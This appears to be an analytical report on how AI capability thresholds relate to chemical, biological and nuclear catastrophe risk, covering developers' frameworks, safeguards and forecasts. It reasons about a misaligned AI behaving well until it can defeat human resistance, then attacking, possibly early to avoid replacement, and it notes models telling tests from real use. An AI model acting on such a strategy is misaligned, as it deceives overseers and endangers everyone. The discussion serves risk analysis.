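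| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Blocks dangerous answers, vets users who need exemptions and guards against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Design and release a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and advises policymakers |
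| Google DeepMind, tracked | Attackers with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that cause significant harm | Adds proportionate safeguards and assesses the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Attackers with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that cause severe harm | Also writes a formal safety case and applies stricter security |

Before 2026, Anthropic called its levels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CBRN-3 was much like CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. CBRN-4 covered substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Google's levels still cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for nuclear and radiological help, which it treats as a subject for research.

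Anthropic's most demanding level, CB-2, requires a model to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one. A model could do that and still be worse than most people at other work. An automated laboratory could meet OpenAI's Critical level by making a single regulated agent without human help, and although such a laboratory would be remarkable, it would not be superintelligent.

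All these levels concern large-scale attacks. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model below High could still help someone kill ten people with a chemical weapon, and those deaths would refute the strict precondition view.

OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A new model can therefore reach High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models offered, which makes High a poor measure of marginal risk. But if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, help could grow a little with every release and never reach the threshold. Anthropic similarly suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for CB-2.

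### From "could not rule out" to "reached"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, without claiming that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time let a model keep ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. The company said it had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. The stricter protections therefore applied because Anthropic could not show that the model was safe, a condition much easier to meet than proof of danger.

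However, Opus 4 fell short of one of Anthropic's own cut-offs for serious risk, a five-fold gain in the company's trial of written plans. Its gain was 2.53-fold. But the group without AI scored 25%, so a five-fold gain would have required a score of 125%, which was impossible unless the marking scale went beyond 100%.

OpenAI moved in the same direction over a few months. In April 2025 it thought its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. By June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach its High threshold, according to Fortune (2025). In July the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as High, also as a precaution. When it released GPT-5 the following month, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully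 help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from other developers in China, Europe and the United States. It used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed the red line for biology and chemistry, but the lab could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line. It said it would need more detailed work to claim anything further.

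Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but they take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time they finish. The 2025 laboratory trial, which included Claude Opus 4, suggests that Anthropic may have been overcautious about that model, but the trial was too small to settle the matter.

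Anthropic's wording became firmer in 2026. It judged CB-1 "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. In June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2. In September the company found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2, about 16 months after it said it could not rule out that a model had reached the lower level.

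OpenAI went through the same progression much faster in cybersecurity, where its framework has a separate Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that level for its forthcoming Astra model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that a model has reached its upper level for biology.

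### Why a level is not a death toll

Saying that a model has reached a danger threshold is a stronger claim than saying that the company could not rule it out. Suppose a company thinks each of five new models has a 30% chance of being able to help novices make a weapon. It cannot rule this out for any of them, so it adds safeguards to all five. On average, one or two of the five would have the ability. Anyone who read all five announcements as "reached" would badly overcount the models that have it, even though the company was sensible to add safeguards each time.

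Even a firm finding that a model has reached a level does not establish how likely anyone is to die. Deaths also depend on how many people attempt an attack, whether safeguards stop them, whether they can get materials and whether the weapon works when they release it. The levels describe what a model could contribute without its safeguards, but most attackers would have to use the model as the company sells it, with its safeguards in place.

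Google DeepMind has come closest to estimating deaths. For its Gemini 3 Pro model in late 2025, it estimated how much additional harm an attacker might cause with the model's help in various scenarios, drawing on published research, past cases, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. The company called the figures highly uncertain because so little data exists, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved attention. The figures do not measure how often such attacks would happen.

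### A forecast of the levels from 2025

In the second half of 2025, one forecaster predicted when AI would probably pass several such levels. The forecaster thought models could already give experts basic help with known threats, and would give novices that help by late 2025, help experts with new threats by late 2026, and help novices with new threats by early 2028. The forecaster equated the late-2025 level with High and CBRN-3, and the late-2026 level with Critical and CBRN-4.

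Whether the forecast date for novices was right depends on which declarations count. Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken precautions at that level by the summer of 2025, before the forecast appeared. The first firmer judgement, "likely crossed", came in April 2026, a few months after the predicted date. That is close for an estimate made with so little evidence. But the forecast and the declarations rest on many of the same tests, so their agreement does not show that novices can make weapons.

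The late-2026 date for experts has not yet passed. It was based partly on the trend in the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. The forecaster expected this length to reach eight hours by about April 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. Despite this faster progress, Anthropic still says that its models fall short of CB-2. The declaration may yet come by December, or software may be a poor guide to biology, where experiments take time and fail for reasons that code does not.

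No company has set a level for AI that helps novices with new threats, so nobody will be able to check the last forecast date against a company's declaration. The forecaster thought this ability might arrive shortly before AGI, which would put even the most demanding of these levels below superintelligence.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels also leave out trained people who want help with a known weapon, the group many biosecurity specialists fear most. The forecaster thought models had been able to help such people for months. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors may partly describe this kind of help. If so, a model between CB-1 and CB-2 could add a good deal of danger without reaching a new level.

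### Rules that companies write for themselves

A company's danger threshold can work like a legal driving age, which determines when people may drive even though their skill doesn't jump on that birthday. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, points out that the High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic technical training, that is the difference between 100 potential attackers and a million. OpenAI has to draw the line somewhere in that range, and the danger could rise smoothly on both sides of it.

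Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Google made the steps between its levels smaller when it added a tracked level in April 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. The levels therefore support the capability-threshold view less than their names suggest. They show where companies change their behaviour, and a company could do that at any convenient point even if the gradual view is correct.

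The companies can also change their thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its upper threshold, CB-2, at a model that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. On 26 May, the company lowered the required damage to about that of COVID-19 but added the condition that the model be able to substitute for scarce specialists. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2.

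That statement sounds close to CBRN-4, the 2025 level, which concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 would have met the February wording, because that wording required greater damage. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. This may well be true, since "significant help" is vague, while testers can look for a model's ability to replace a specialist. But outsiders cannot tell whether models are becoming more dangerous simply by comparing the 2025 declarations with those of 2026.

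Nobody outside the companies has to agree with their assessments. At Anthropic, staff draft the assessment, and the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only if a model can largely automate AI research and the company has removed important material from its public report, so reaching CB-2 would not be enough to require it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can ask for a review in other cases. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, which management can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability even if the company ran it in good faith.

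Caution and competition push these judgements in opposite directions. A cautious company will apply a level too early, as Anthropic may have done with Opus 4, and it may not mind the publicity, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. But strict safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate biologists by blocking their questions. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Google considers whether other public models are equally capable and less protected when it decides what risk to accept.

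Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, it recommends security strong enough to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but does not promise to provide this alone.

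Developers are likely to feel the most pressure to understate a danger when admitting it would impose the heaviest requirements on them. By September 2026 Anthropic had been running its stricter protections for over a year, so saying that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 required little change. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to halt development if one of its models reached Critical in biology before the company had specified adequate safeguards. A developer's statement that a model has reached a level with heavy requirements therefore deserves more trust than a statement that it has not.

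The developers' judgements are still evidence against the usual argument for the strict view. Developers have tested these models more than anyone else, without the safeguards that outsiders usually face, and they judge that models well short of superintelligence could seriously help attackers. But the developers are interested parties, and the laboratory trial has not yet confirmed their judgement for novices.

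### Safeguards on models and on DNA orders

For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers and vets users. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer what it should refuse, and watches for signs of misuse. It protects the model's weights because a thief could run a stolen copy without any of these controls.

When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard must stop. It reasoned that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft is. Google, by contrast, raised its standard for the critical level in April 2026 to cover insider threats and well-resourced groups outside government.

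Experts disagree about how much model safeguards reduce the overall risk. Checks on physical materials work no matter which model an attacker used, including an open-weight one. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity, so an attacker with excellent instructions from a chatbot might still fail to get the DNA.

But as of 2025, many suppliers did not belong to the main industry group that commits its members to screening, and few had a strong legal duty to screen orders. AI could also weaken screening by helping someone disguise an order. When SecureBio tested Anthropic's models in 2025, none produced a working design that would have passed screening. Later models may do better, so companies will have to update their screening methods.

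DNA screening can stop only attackers who need to order DNA, so it does nothing against most chemical weapons. It would not have stopped the Army researcher whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters, because he already worked with the bacterium.

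## How the answer changes with the weapon and the number of deaths

AI advice, like DNA screening, matters much more for some weapons than for others. It can make up for missing knowledge, but for some weapons the attacker mainly lacks material. Some weapons could hardly kill a million people even with the best advice. So no single threshold of AI capability covers every case. The death tolls in the table below are rough orders of magnitude, and "advice" means help from AI short of superintelligence.

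| Weapon | Main barrier | Does AI advice affect it? | Possible deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Getting enough material and spreading it | Partly, by helping trained people with chemistry and planning | Up to hundreds for a group, thousands for a state |
| Known biological | Practical skill and access to the pathogen | Partly, and probably more for trained people than for novices | Few to thousands if it doesn't spread between people, possibly millions if it does |
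| Novel biological | Predicting how a new design will behave in people, then making it | Partly, through specialised design tools | Unknown, in principle more than any past pandemic |
| Radiological | Getting strong radioactive material | Very little | Usually few |
| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | Hardly at all for a group, somewhat for a state | Tens of thousands or more from one bomb, hundreds of millions in a large war |

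### Weapons limited by material

Chemical and radiological weapons don't multiply after their release, so the number of deaths depends on how much material the attacker has and how well they spread it. In 1988 the Iraqi air force killed up to about 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. It was one of the deadliest chemical attacks ever on civilians, and it required a state with factories and aircraft.

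Better planning might have raised the death toll of Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo from 14 to hundreds, so AI advice could matter a great deal at that scale. Advice alone seems unlikely to take a group from hundreds of deaths to hundreds of thousands, because the group would also need far more material and the means to deliver it. A more toxic chemical would reduce the amount needed, but known ones are already toxic enough, and poor delivery limited the deaths in Tokyo more than toxicity did.

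Bengio and colleagues report that developers are adding chat interfaces to chemical and biological design software, which lets people without expertise operate it. They found little research on how much this helps, and the effect on overall risk is unclear.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Its main effects are contamination, fear and cleanup costs. A radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 contaminated hundreds of people and killed four. The strict precondition view may be right about radiological weapons, but only because they rarely cause mass death, and superintelligence would not obviously change that.

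For a non-state group, the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). Even a chatbot that could explain all the physics would not give terrorists this material. Governments restrict it, as they do the ingredients of chemical weapons, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states limited the spread of nuclear weapons by securing uranium.

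The need for enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon is the best example of a barrier that AI advice doesn't remove. Advice from a superintelligence wouldn't supply the uranium either, so the example gives little support to the claim that superintelligence would remove the barrier. A state can build the enrichment plants, and AI might help its engineers finish sooner, though several states built them decades before such help existed.

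Groups that hold territory have also asked AI for help with delivering weapons. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes a cell in northern Yemen that tried to use Claude to build guided rockets and missiles, including one with a claimed range of 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic banned the accounts and found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. A missile could carry a weapon of mass destruction, though it is not one itself under the 1948 definition.

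### Known pathogens and new ones

A contagious pathogen breaks the link between material and deaths. Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of people whom each infected person infects at the start of an outbreak. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the simplest model gives the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, as the solution of:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

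For *R* = 0.9 the share is almost zero, for *R* = 1.5 it is 58%, and for *R* = 2 it is 80%. The amount released does not appear in the equation. The model leaves out vaccines, existing immunity and people staying at home, so it overestimates how far a real outbreak would spread. Still, it explains why experts who worry about small groups killing millions focus mostly on biological weapons.

Pathogens that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, are more like chemical weapons. For known pathogens that do spread, the barriers are access to the pathogen and those the laboratory trial tested. The world already has vaccines or some immunity against many of these pathogens.

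The argument that mass death would require highly capable AI is strongest for new pathogens. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has warned that an adversary could use superintelligence to "design a bioweapon". But he doesn't treat superintelligence as a requirement, since he added that the biological abilities of existing models had become quite significant.

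In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineer who uses AI design tools every day argues that they already let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses, but cannot invent a virus "from whole cloth". He rejects both the extreme view that an AI cleverer than any human will invent a virus that destroys civilisation and the opposite view that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do.

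His best evidence of progress concerns proteins. In 2022 perhaps one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in the laboratory, and by 2025 about half did. A much smaller team can now do the work because it needs far fewer attempts.

Design tools have also produced whole viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained AI models on large collections of DNA and then on a small bacterial virus and thousands of its relatives. They made and tested 285 of the resulting designs, and 16 worked. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that some of the 16 reproduced faster than the natural virus, and that one contained a protein from a more distant relative that human engineers had tried and failed to make work in the natural virus. *Science* published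 the study in August 2026.

Chan and colleagues treat the steps from prediction to weapon as separate achievements: predicting what a protein does, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, making a living virus from it, and giving that virus harmful properties. The work on bacterial viruses produced living viruses, but their genomes were only about 5,400 DNA letters long. Nobody has published a demonstration of the last step in a new human pathogen. Bengio and colleagues write that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones, but a design on a computer may not work.

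The designs that worked were also all at least 92% identical to an existing virus, according to War on the Rocks. That similarity offers limited reassurance, because small genetic differences can have very large effects. The virus that causes COVID-19 shares about 96% of its genome with a bat virus that is not known to infect people.

Data may be the more serious limit. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm* that the researchers had over 14,000 related genomes to train on, whereas data on what makes a virus spread between people are very scarce. He also asks whether the study was a success for AI, given that 269 designs failed. Coller draws the opposite lesson from the same study in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*. He thinks it "would not be terribly difficult" for someone with a properly trained model to produce a gravely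 dangerous design.

Wain-Hobson's argument is stronger on present evidence. Coller's claim depends on the model being properly trained, and it might not be, because data are scarce. The failure rate matters less, since a researcher who can test hundreds of designs needs only a few to work. But while researchers can test this way with viruses that infect bacteria, nobody can safely measure how well a new virus spreads between people.

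The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence than it would be in most fields, because responsible scientists would refuse to attempt one. Wain-Hobson reports that American policy now prohibits turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. The published record might therefore look much the same even if tools could already design such pathogens.

None of this makes superintelligence necessary. The missing ability, predicting how a new virus will behave in people, is specific enough that a specialised tool might acquire it. Such tools cost far less to build than the leading chatbots, so a developer that nobody is watching could cross the threshold. The case of new pathogens therefore supports the capability-threshold view better than the strict one.

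Mirror organisms are further off. Chan and colleagues report that scientists have made mirror-image molecules and parts of the cell's machinery, but nothing that can reproduce itself. Some scientists think mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. AI could speed up the work, though present models predict mirror components poorly because they have so little data to train on. If human scientists could make mirror bacteria on their own in a few decades, superintelligence would shorten the wait but isn't required.

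### AI in nuclear command

AI could also contribute to nuclear deaths without helping anyone build a bomb. Nuclear states already have the weapons, and an AI system that misread a warning or gave bad advice could lead one of these states to launch them.

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report the alarm as a confirmed attack, because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a mistaken retaliation, although his superiors might also have doubted the alarm.

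That system was far simpler than today's AI, and its weakness made it dangerous. A better system would make fewer such mistakes, so this kind of accident becomes less likely as AI improves, contrary to the usual idea that AI becomes dangerous above some threshold of capability. If an AI produced a false alarm and a leader launched because of it, the deaths would be AI-enabled and would refute the strict view.

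Early warning is already partly automated. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects the question of where to use AI to become more pressing as the United States modernises its nuclear command systems. She also thinks AI could improve how those systems process and check information. On balance, AI could raise or lower the risk of war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that states are bringing AI into nuclear systems before they have the safety rules to manage it.

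A different danger is that more capable AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that states rely on to survive a first strike and retaliate, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. A government that expected to lose this protection might attack before that happened. Finding submarines would take very good detection, but not an AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports a King's College London study in which advanced models turned to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. Pravda.Ru is an unreliable outlet, and how models behave when playing leaders in a simulation is a poor guide to what a real government would do with their advice. The article also states that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

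Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for superintelligence, but Trump and his officials use the term for AI of any kind, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. News of an agreement on "superintelligence" may therefore concern ordinary models.

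In China's official account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Requiring a human to approve every launch would also not prevent a repeat of 1983, because a person who believes a false alarm can still approve one.

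### From one death to a tenth of humanity

The strict view becomes easier to defend as the death toll rises, partly because there are fewer ways to kill so many people and fewer attempts. Suppose that AI short of superintelligence is decisive in one attack in a hundred. If there are 200 small attacks before superintelligence arrives, the chance that AI is decisive in none of them is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). If there are only five attempts at much larger attacks, the chance is 95%. The strict prediction would then probably come true for large attacks, even though weaker AI could have enabled one.

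For **a single death**, the gradual view is the most plausible. A small improvement in an attacker's knowledge or planning could be enough to kill one person with a toxic chemical. This might already have happened without investigators noticing AI's part.

**100 deaths** is about seven times the toll of the Tokyo subway attack. A chemical or biological attack in a crowded place could kill this many people. The gradual view still fits best, because groups like Aum have come close enough for modest help to matter. For untrained individuals, who start much further away, the threshold view is about as plausible as the gradual one.

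At 100,000 deaths, chemical and radiological attacks by small groups practically drop out, leaving a contagious pathogen, a nuclear weapon or an attack by a state. The threshold view becomes most plausible for small groups, because every stage of a biological attack has to work, so advice that gets someone through nine stages out of ten still results in a failed attempt. The number of people capable of such an attack also rises less smoothly as AI improves when hardly anyone is close to being able to carry out every stage.

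**One million deaths.** A pathogen would have to kill this many people despite vaccines, treatment and quarantine, so it would more likely be an altered or new one. A reasonable guess is that a well-funded team would need AI at Anthropic's CB-2 level, which concerns help with new weapons. States may need less help. Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve a state's chances by a smaller proportion than a beginner's, but they point out that a state with specialists and laboratories could do more damage with even a modest improvement.

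**A tenth of humanity** is over 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 1% to 5% of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed less than 1%, so a pathogen would have to be far worse than either. The strict view is more plausible here than at any smaller toll, but a threshold below superintelligence is still more likely, because a specialised design tool might be enough. A large nuclear war started by a false alarm could also kill this many people, directly or through famine, without any advanced AI.

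### Why an AI catastrophe might kill everyone or hardly anyone

The Manifold comment apparently by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people who most fear superintelligence, does not blame it for every catastrophe on this scale. It argues that if most AI catastrophes that kill more than 5% of humans, the market's cut-off, go on to kill everyone, then the market would probably pay out only after some other kind of catastrophe, one that left most people alive and Manifold still operating. The comment's example was a person using lesser AI to make a pandemic.

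Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence turns on humanity, and that only one in 20 such cases stops at a partial catastrophe. The chance of a partial catastrophe from superintelligence is then 0.5%. If the chance of a pandemic of the same size made with lesser AI is 1%, lesser AI accounts for two-thirds of the risk of a partial catastrophe, even though superintelligence is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe of some kind.

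The argument is based on the assumption that AI short of superintelligence could help kill half a billion people, which contradicts the strict view. It doesn't show that such a pandemic is likely, and it doesn't include the claim that present models could make one.

A reply to the comment asked why the number of deaths should cluster at two extremes, and which part of the model makes AI jump suddenly from "kills no-one" to "kills everyone". No one answered it in the thread. The best available answer is that the jump comes from the AI's chance of defeating all human resistance. An AI whose aims conflict with ours would gain nothing by killing a million people if the survivors then shut it down, so it would do better to behave well until it could win. Once it could, it would have a reason to leave nobody able to fight back. A small gain in ability could therefore take it from not attacking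 at all to attacking successfully.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison supports the idea of a sudden and overwhelming advantage, but the conquest left survivors. An argument for extinction therefore needs a further premise, for example that the AI has no use for people or wants everything they live on.

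Contagion creates another kind of jump, because an outbreak dies out if *R* is just below 1 and can reach much of the world if *R* is well above 1. But that jump doesn't mean everyone dies. A disease that infected 80% of people and killed one in 12 of them would kill about 7% of humanity, or roughly half a billion people. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that a partial catastrophe would be a pandemic.

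There are also reasons to expect something in between. An AI might attack before it was sure of winning because it expected its developers to replace it. Several AIs might fight one another, or an attack might go wrong. The conclusion about pandemics depends on how likely such outcomes are. In the example above, if superintelligence stopped at a partial toll half the time, the chance of a partial toll by that route would be 5%, five times the chance of the pandemic made with lesser AI.

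*The curve of AI death*, a pseudonymous forum post, instead starts from the observation that the tolls of plagues and many other disasters follow a power law, in which the chance of at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α). Each tenfold increase in deaths then reduces the probability by the same factor, with no gap at intermediate death tolls. Killing everyone means 20 times as many deaths as killing 5% of people, so if α were 0.5, about 22% of catastrophes that killed at least 5% would kill everyone (20^(−0.5) ≈ 0.22). For "most" of them to do so, α would have to be below about 0.23, which would make the largest disasters remarkably common compared with smaller ones.

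A power law is a sensible starting point for accidents and misuse. It is less convincing for an AI that deliberately tries to kill everyone, because such an AI, unlike a plague, could adapt its plans to find the last survivors. On another Manifold market, a handful of traders put an 87% chance on the hundredth death caused by AI agents coming more than a year before any event that kills a billion people. If they are right, that wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions and allows for smaller accidents first.

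## What forecasters have estimated

Few people have forecast deaths from AI-enabled WMD specifically. Most published forecasts cover either a narrower event, such as an epidemic started by a single attacker, or a much broader one, such as any AI disaster that kills many people or costs a lot of money. Some forecasts come from specialists in biology or AI, and others from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters usually know less about the subject than the specialists but have more practice at putting numbers on uncertain events.

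### Epidemics if AI reaches certain abilities

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. About four in five of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

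The institute then asked them to suppose that AI had gained one of 13 abilities by early 2026. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the other abilities raised it by about as much, and the 22 superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14% (1 − 0.985¹⁰).

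Most participants did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already could. They think models can probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, which is a second ability on the list.

This does not mean that the present risk is 1.5%. Forecasters who expect an ability to arrive in 2032, when asked to suppose that it arrived in 2026, will probably imagine that AI is advancing much faster than they thought and that other dangerous abilities will soon follow. Their answers then reflect those assumptions as well as the test score. They may also decide that the test matters less once a model has passed it. Later forecasts suggest that something like this happened, because the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed about the laboratory trial still started from 0.3% for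 2028, although o3 had already matched the virologists.

Another pair of answers suggests that the figures are imprecise. The median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and a higher risk, 1.5%, if AI scored highly on a written test. Yet half of all non-experts being able to make influenza sounds far more dangerous than a chatbot being good at troubleshooting. Perhaps the experts thought that a model as good as the best virologists could help with worse things than influenza. More likely, risks of 1.25% and 1.5% are too close for them or anyone else to tell apart.

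Forecasters expected models to take years longer than they did to match the virologists in written tests, but they also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. If the errors made so far persist, forecasters are probably predicting dangerous abilities too late and overestimating their effects.

### A model of lone attackers

Luca Righetti of the research group GovAI, who also worked on the laboratory trial, has estimated the risk by breaking it into parts. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, he considers only lone attackers and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax.

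His figures differ between versions. On GovAI's web page for *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the annual probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI. In the full 2025 report, it rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The full report is probably the later version, because it includes thanks to peer reviewers.

The full report divides people into three groups. For each group, Righetti estimates its size, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would catch or stop, and the number who would try in a given year. His AI scenario assumes that models can guide people through the laboratory work and the planning. The table gives his central estimates.

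| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus, without and with AI | Would try each year, per million, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% and 40% | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% and 11% | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% and 1% | 0.01 and 0.02 |

Multiplying across the rows gives the expected number of attempts by people who could make the virus, before any arrests. AI raises that number from about 0.017 a year, or one attempt every 60 years, to about 0.19 a year, or one every five years. Righetti also assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a possible range of 100,000 to 10 million. His published probabilities come from simulations that draw each input from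 a range, so the central estimates don't reproduce them exactly.

The table also shows that most of the added danger comes from people who are not trained biologists. Without AI, trained biologists account for about half of the attempts, because so few other people have the skill. With AI, their share falls to about a tenth, because the number of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million. If AI helped only the biologists, attempts would rise by about half. The biosecurity specialists who worry more about skilled attackers than novices would presumably dispute this part of the model.

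They could reasonably do so, because the result depends on how many graduates AI could train and how many of them would want to start an epidemic. Righetti assumes that people outside biology would be twice as likely to try if AI could coach them. Without that assumption, attempts would increase six-fold instead of eleven-fold. There have been too few biological attacks to check either rate.

Righetti acknowledges that his estimates are uncertain. His 90% range for the annual probability is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without AI is higher than his central estimate with AI. He also points out that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions from similar models. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his estimates, and their median answers were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

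The full report puts the expected toll at 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. If AI also helped attackers discover dangerous new viruses, the expected toll would rise to 50,000. These figures are averages over many possible years, and in nearly all of those years such an attack kills nobody.

Nobody has yet shown that a model meets the conditions of the AI scenario. One condition is a randomised trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such gain, though its margin of error would still allow for a gain of about 11 percentage points. But a model would only need to be a good tutor and planner to meet the conditions, so Righetti's estimate is a forecast of substantial danger from AI well short of superintelligence.

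### How much safeguards would help

The experts in the 2025 study thought two safeguards would remove most of the risk added by AI. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but only to 0.4% if the safeguards were also in place.

The measures were demanding, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts had to assume that leading models were proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, and that major economies required companies that make DNA and similar material to screen both customers and orders. Neither assumption holds in 2026. Open-weight models answer virology questions about as well as closed ones, and in 2025 few suppliers of DNA had a strong legal duty to screen orders. The 0.4% figure is therefore an estimate of what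 governments and companies could achieve, and is of little use for judging how well people are protected now.

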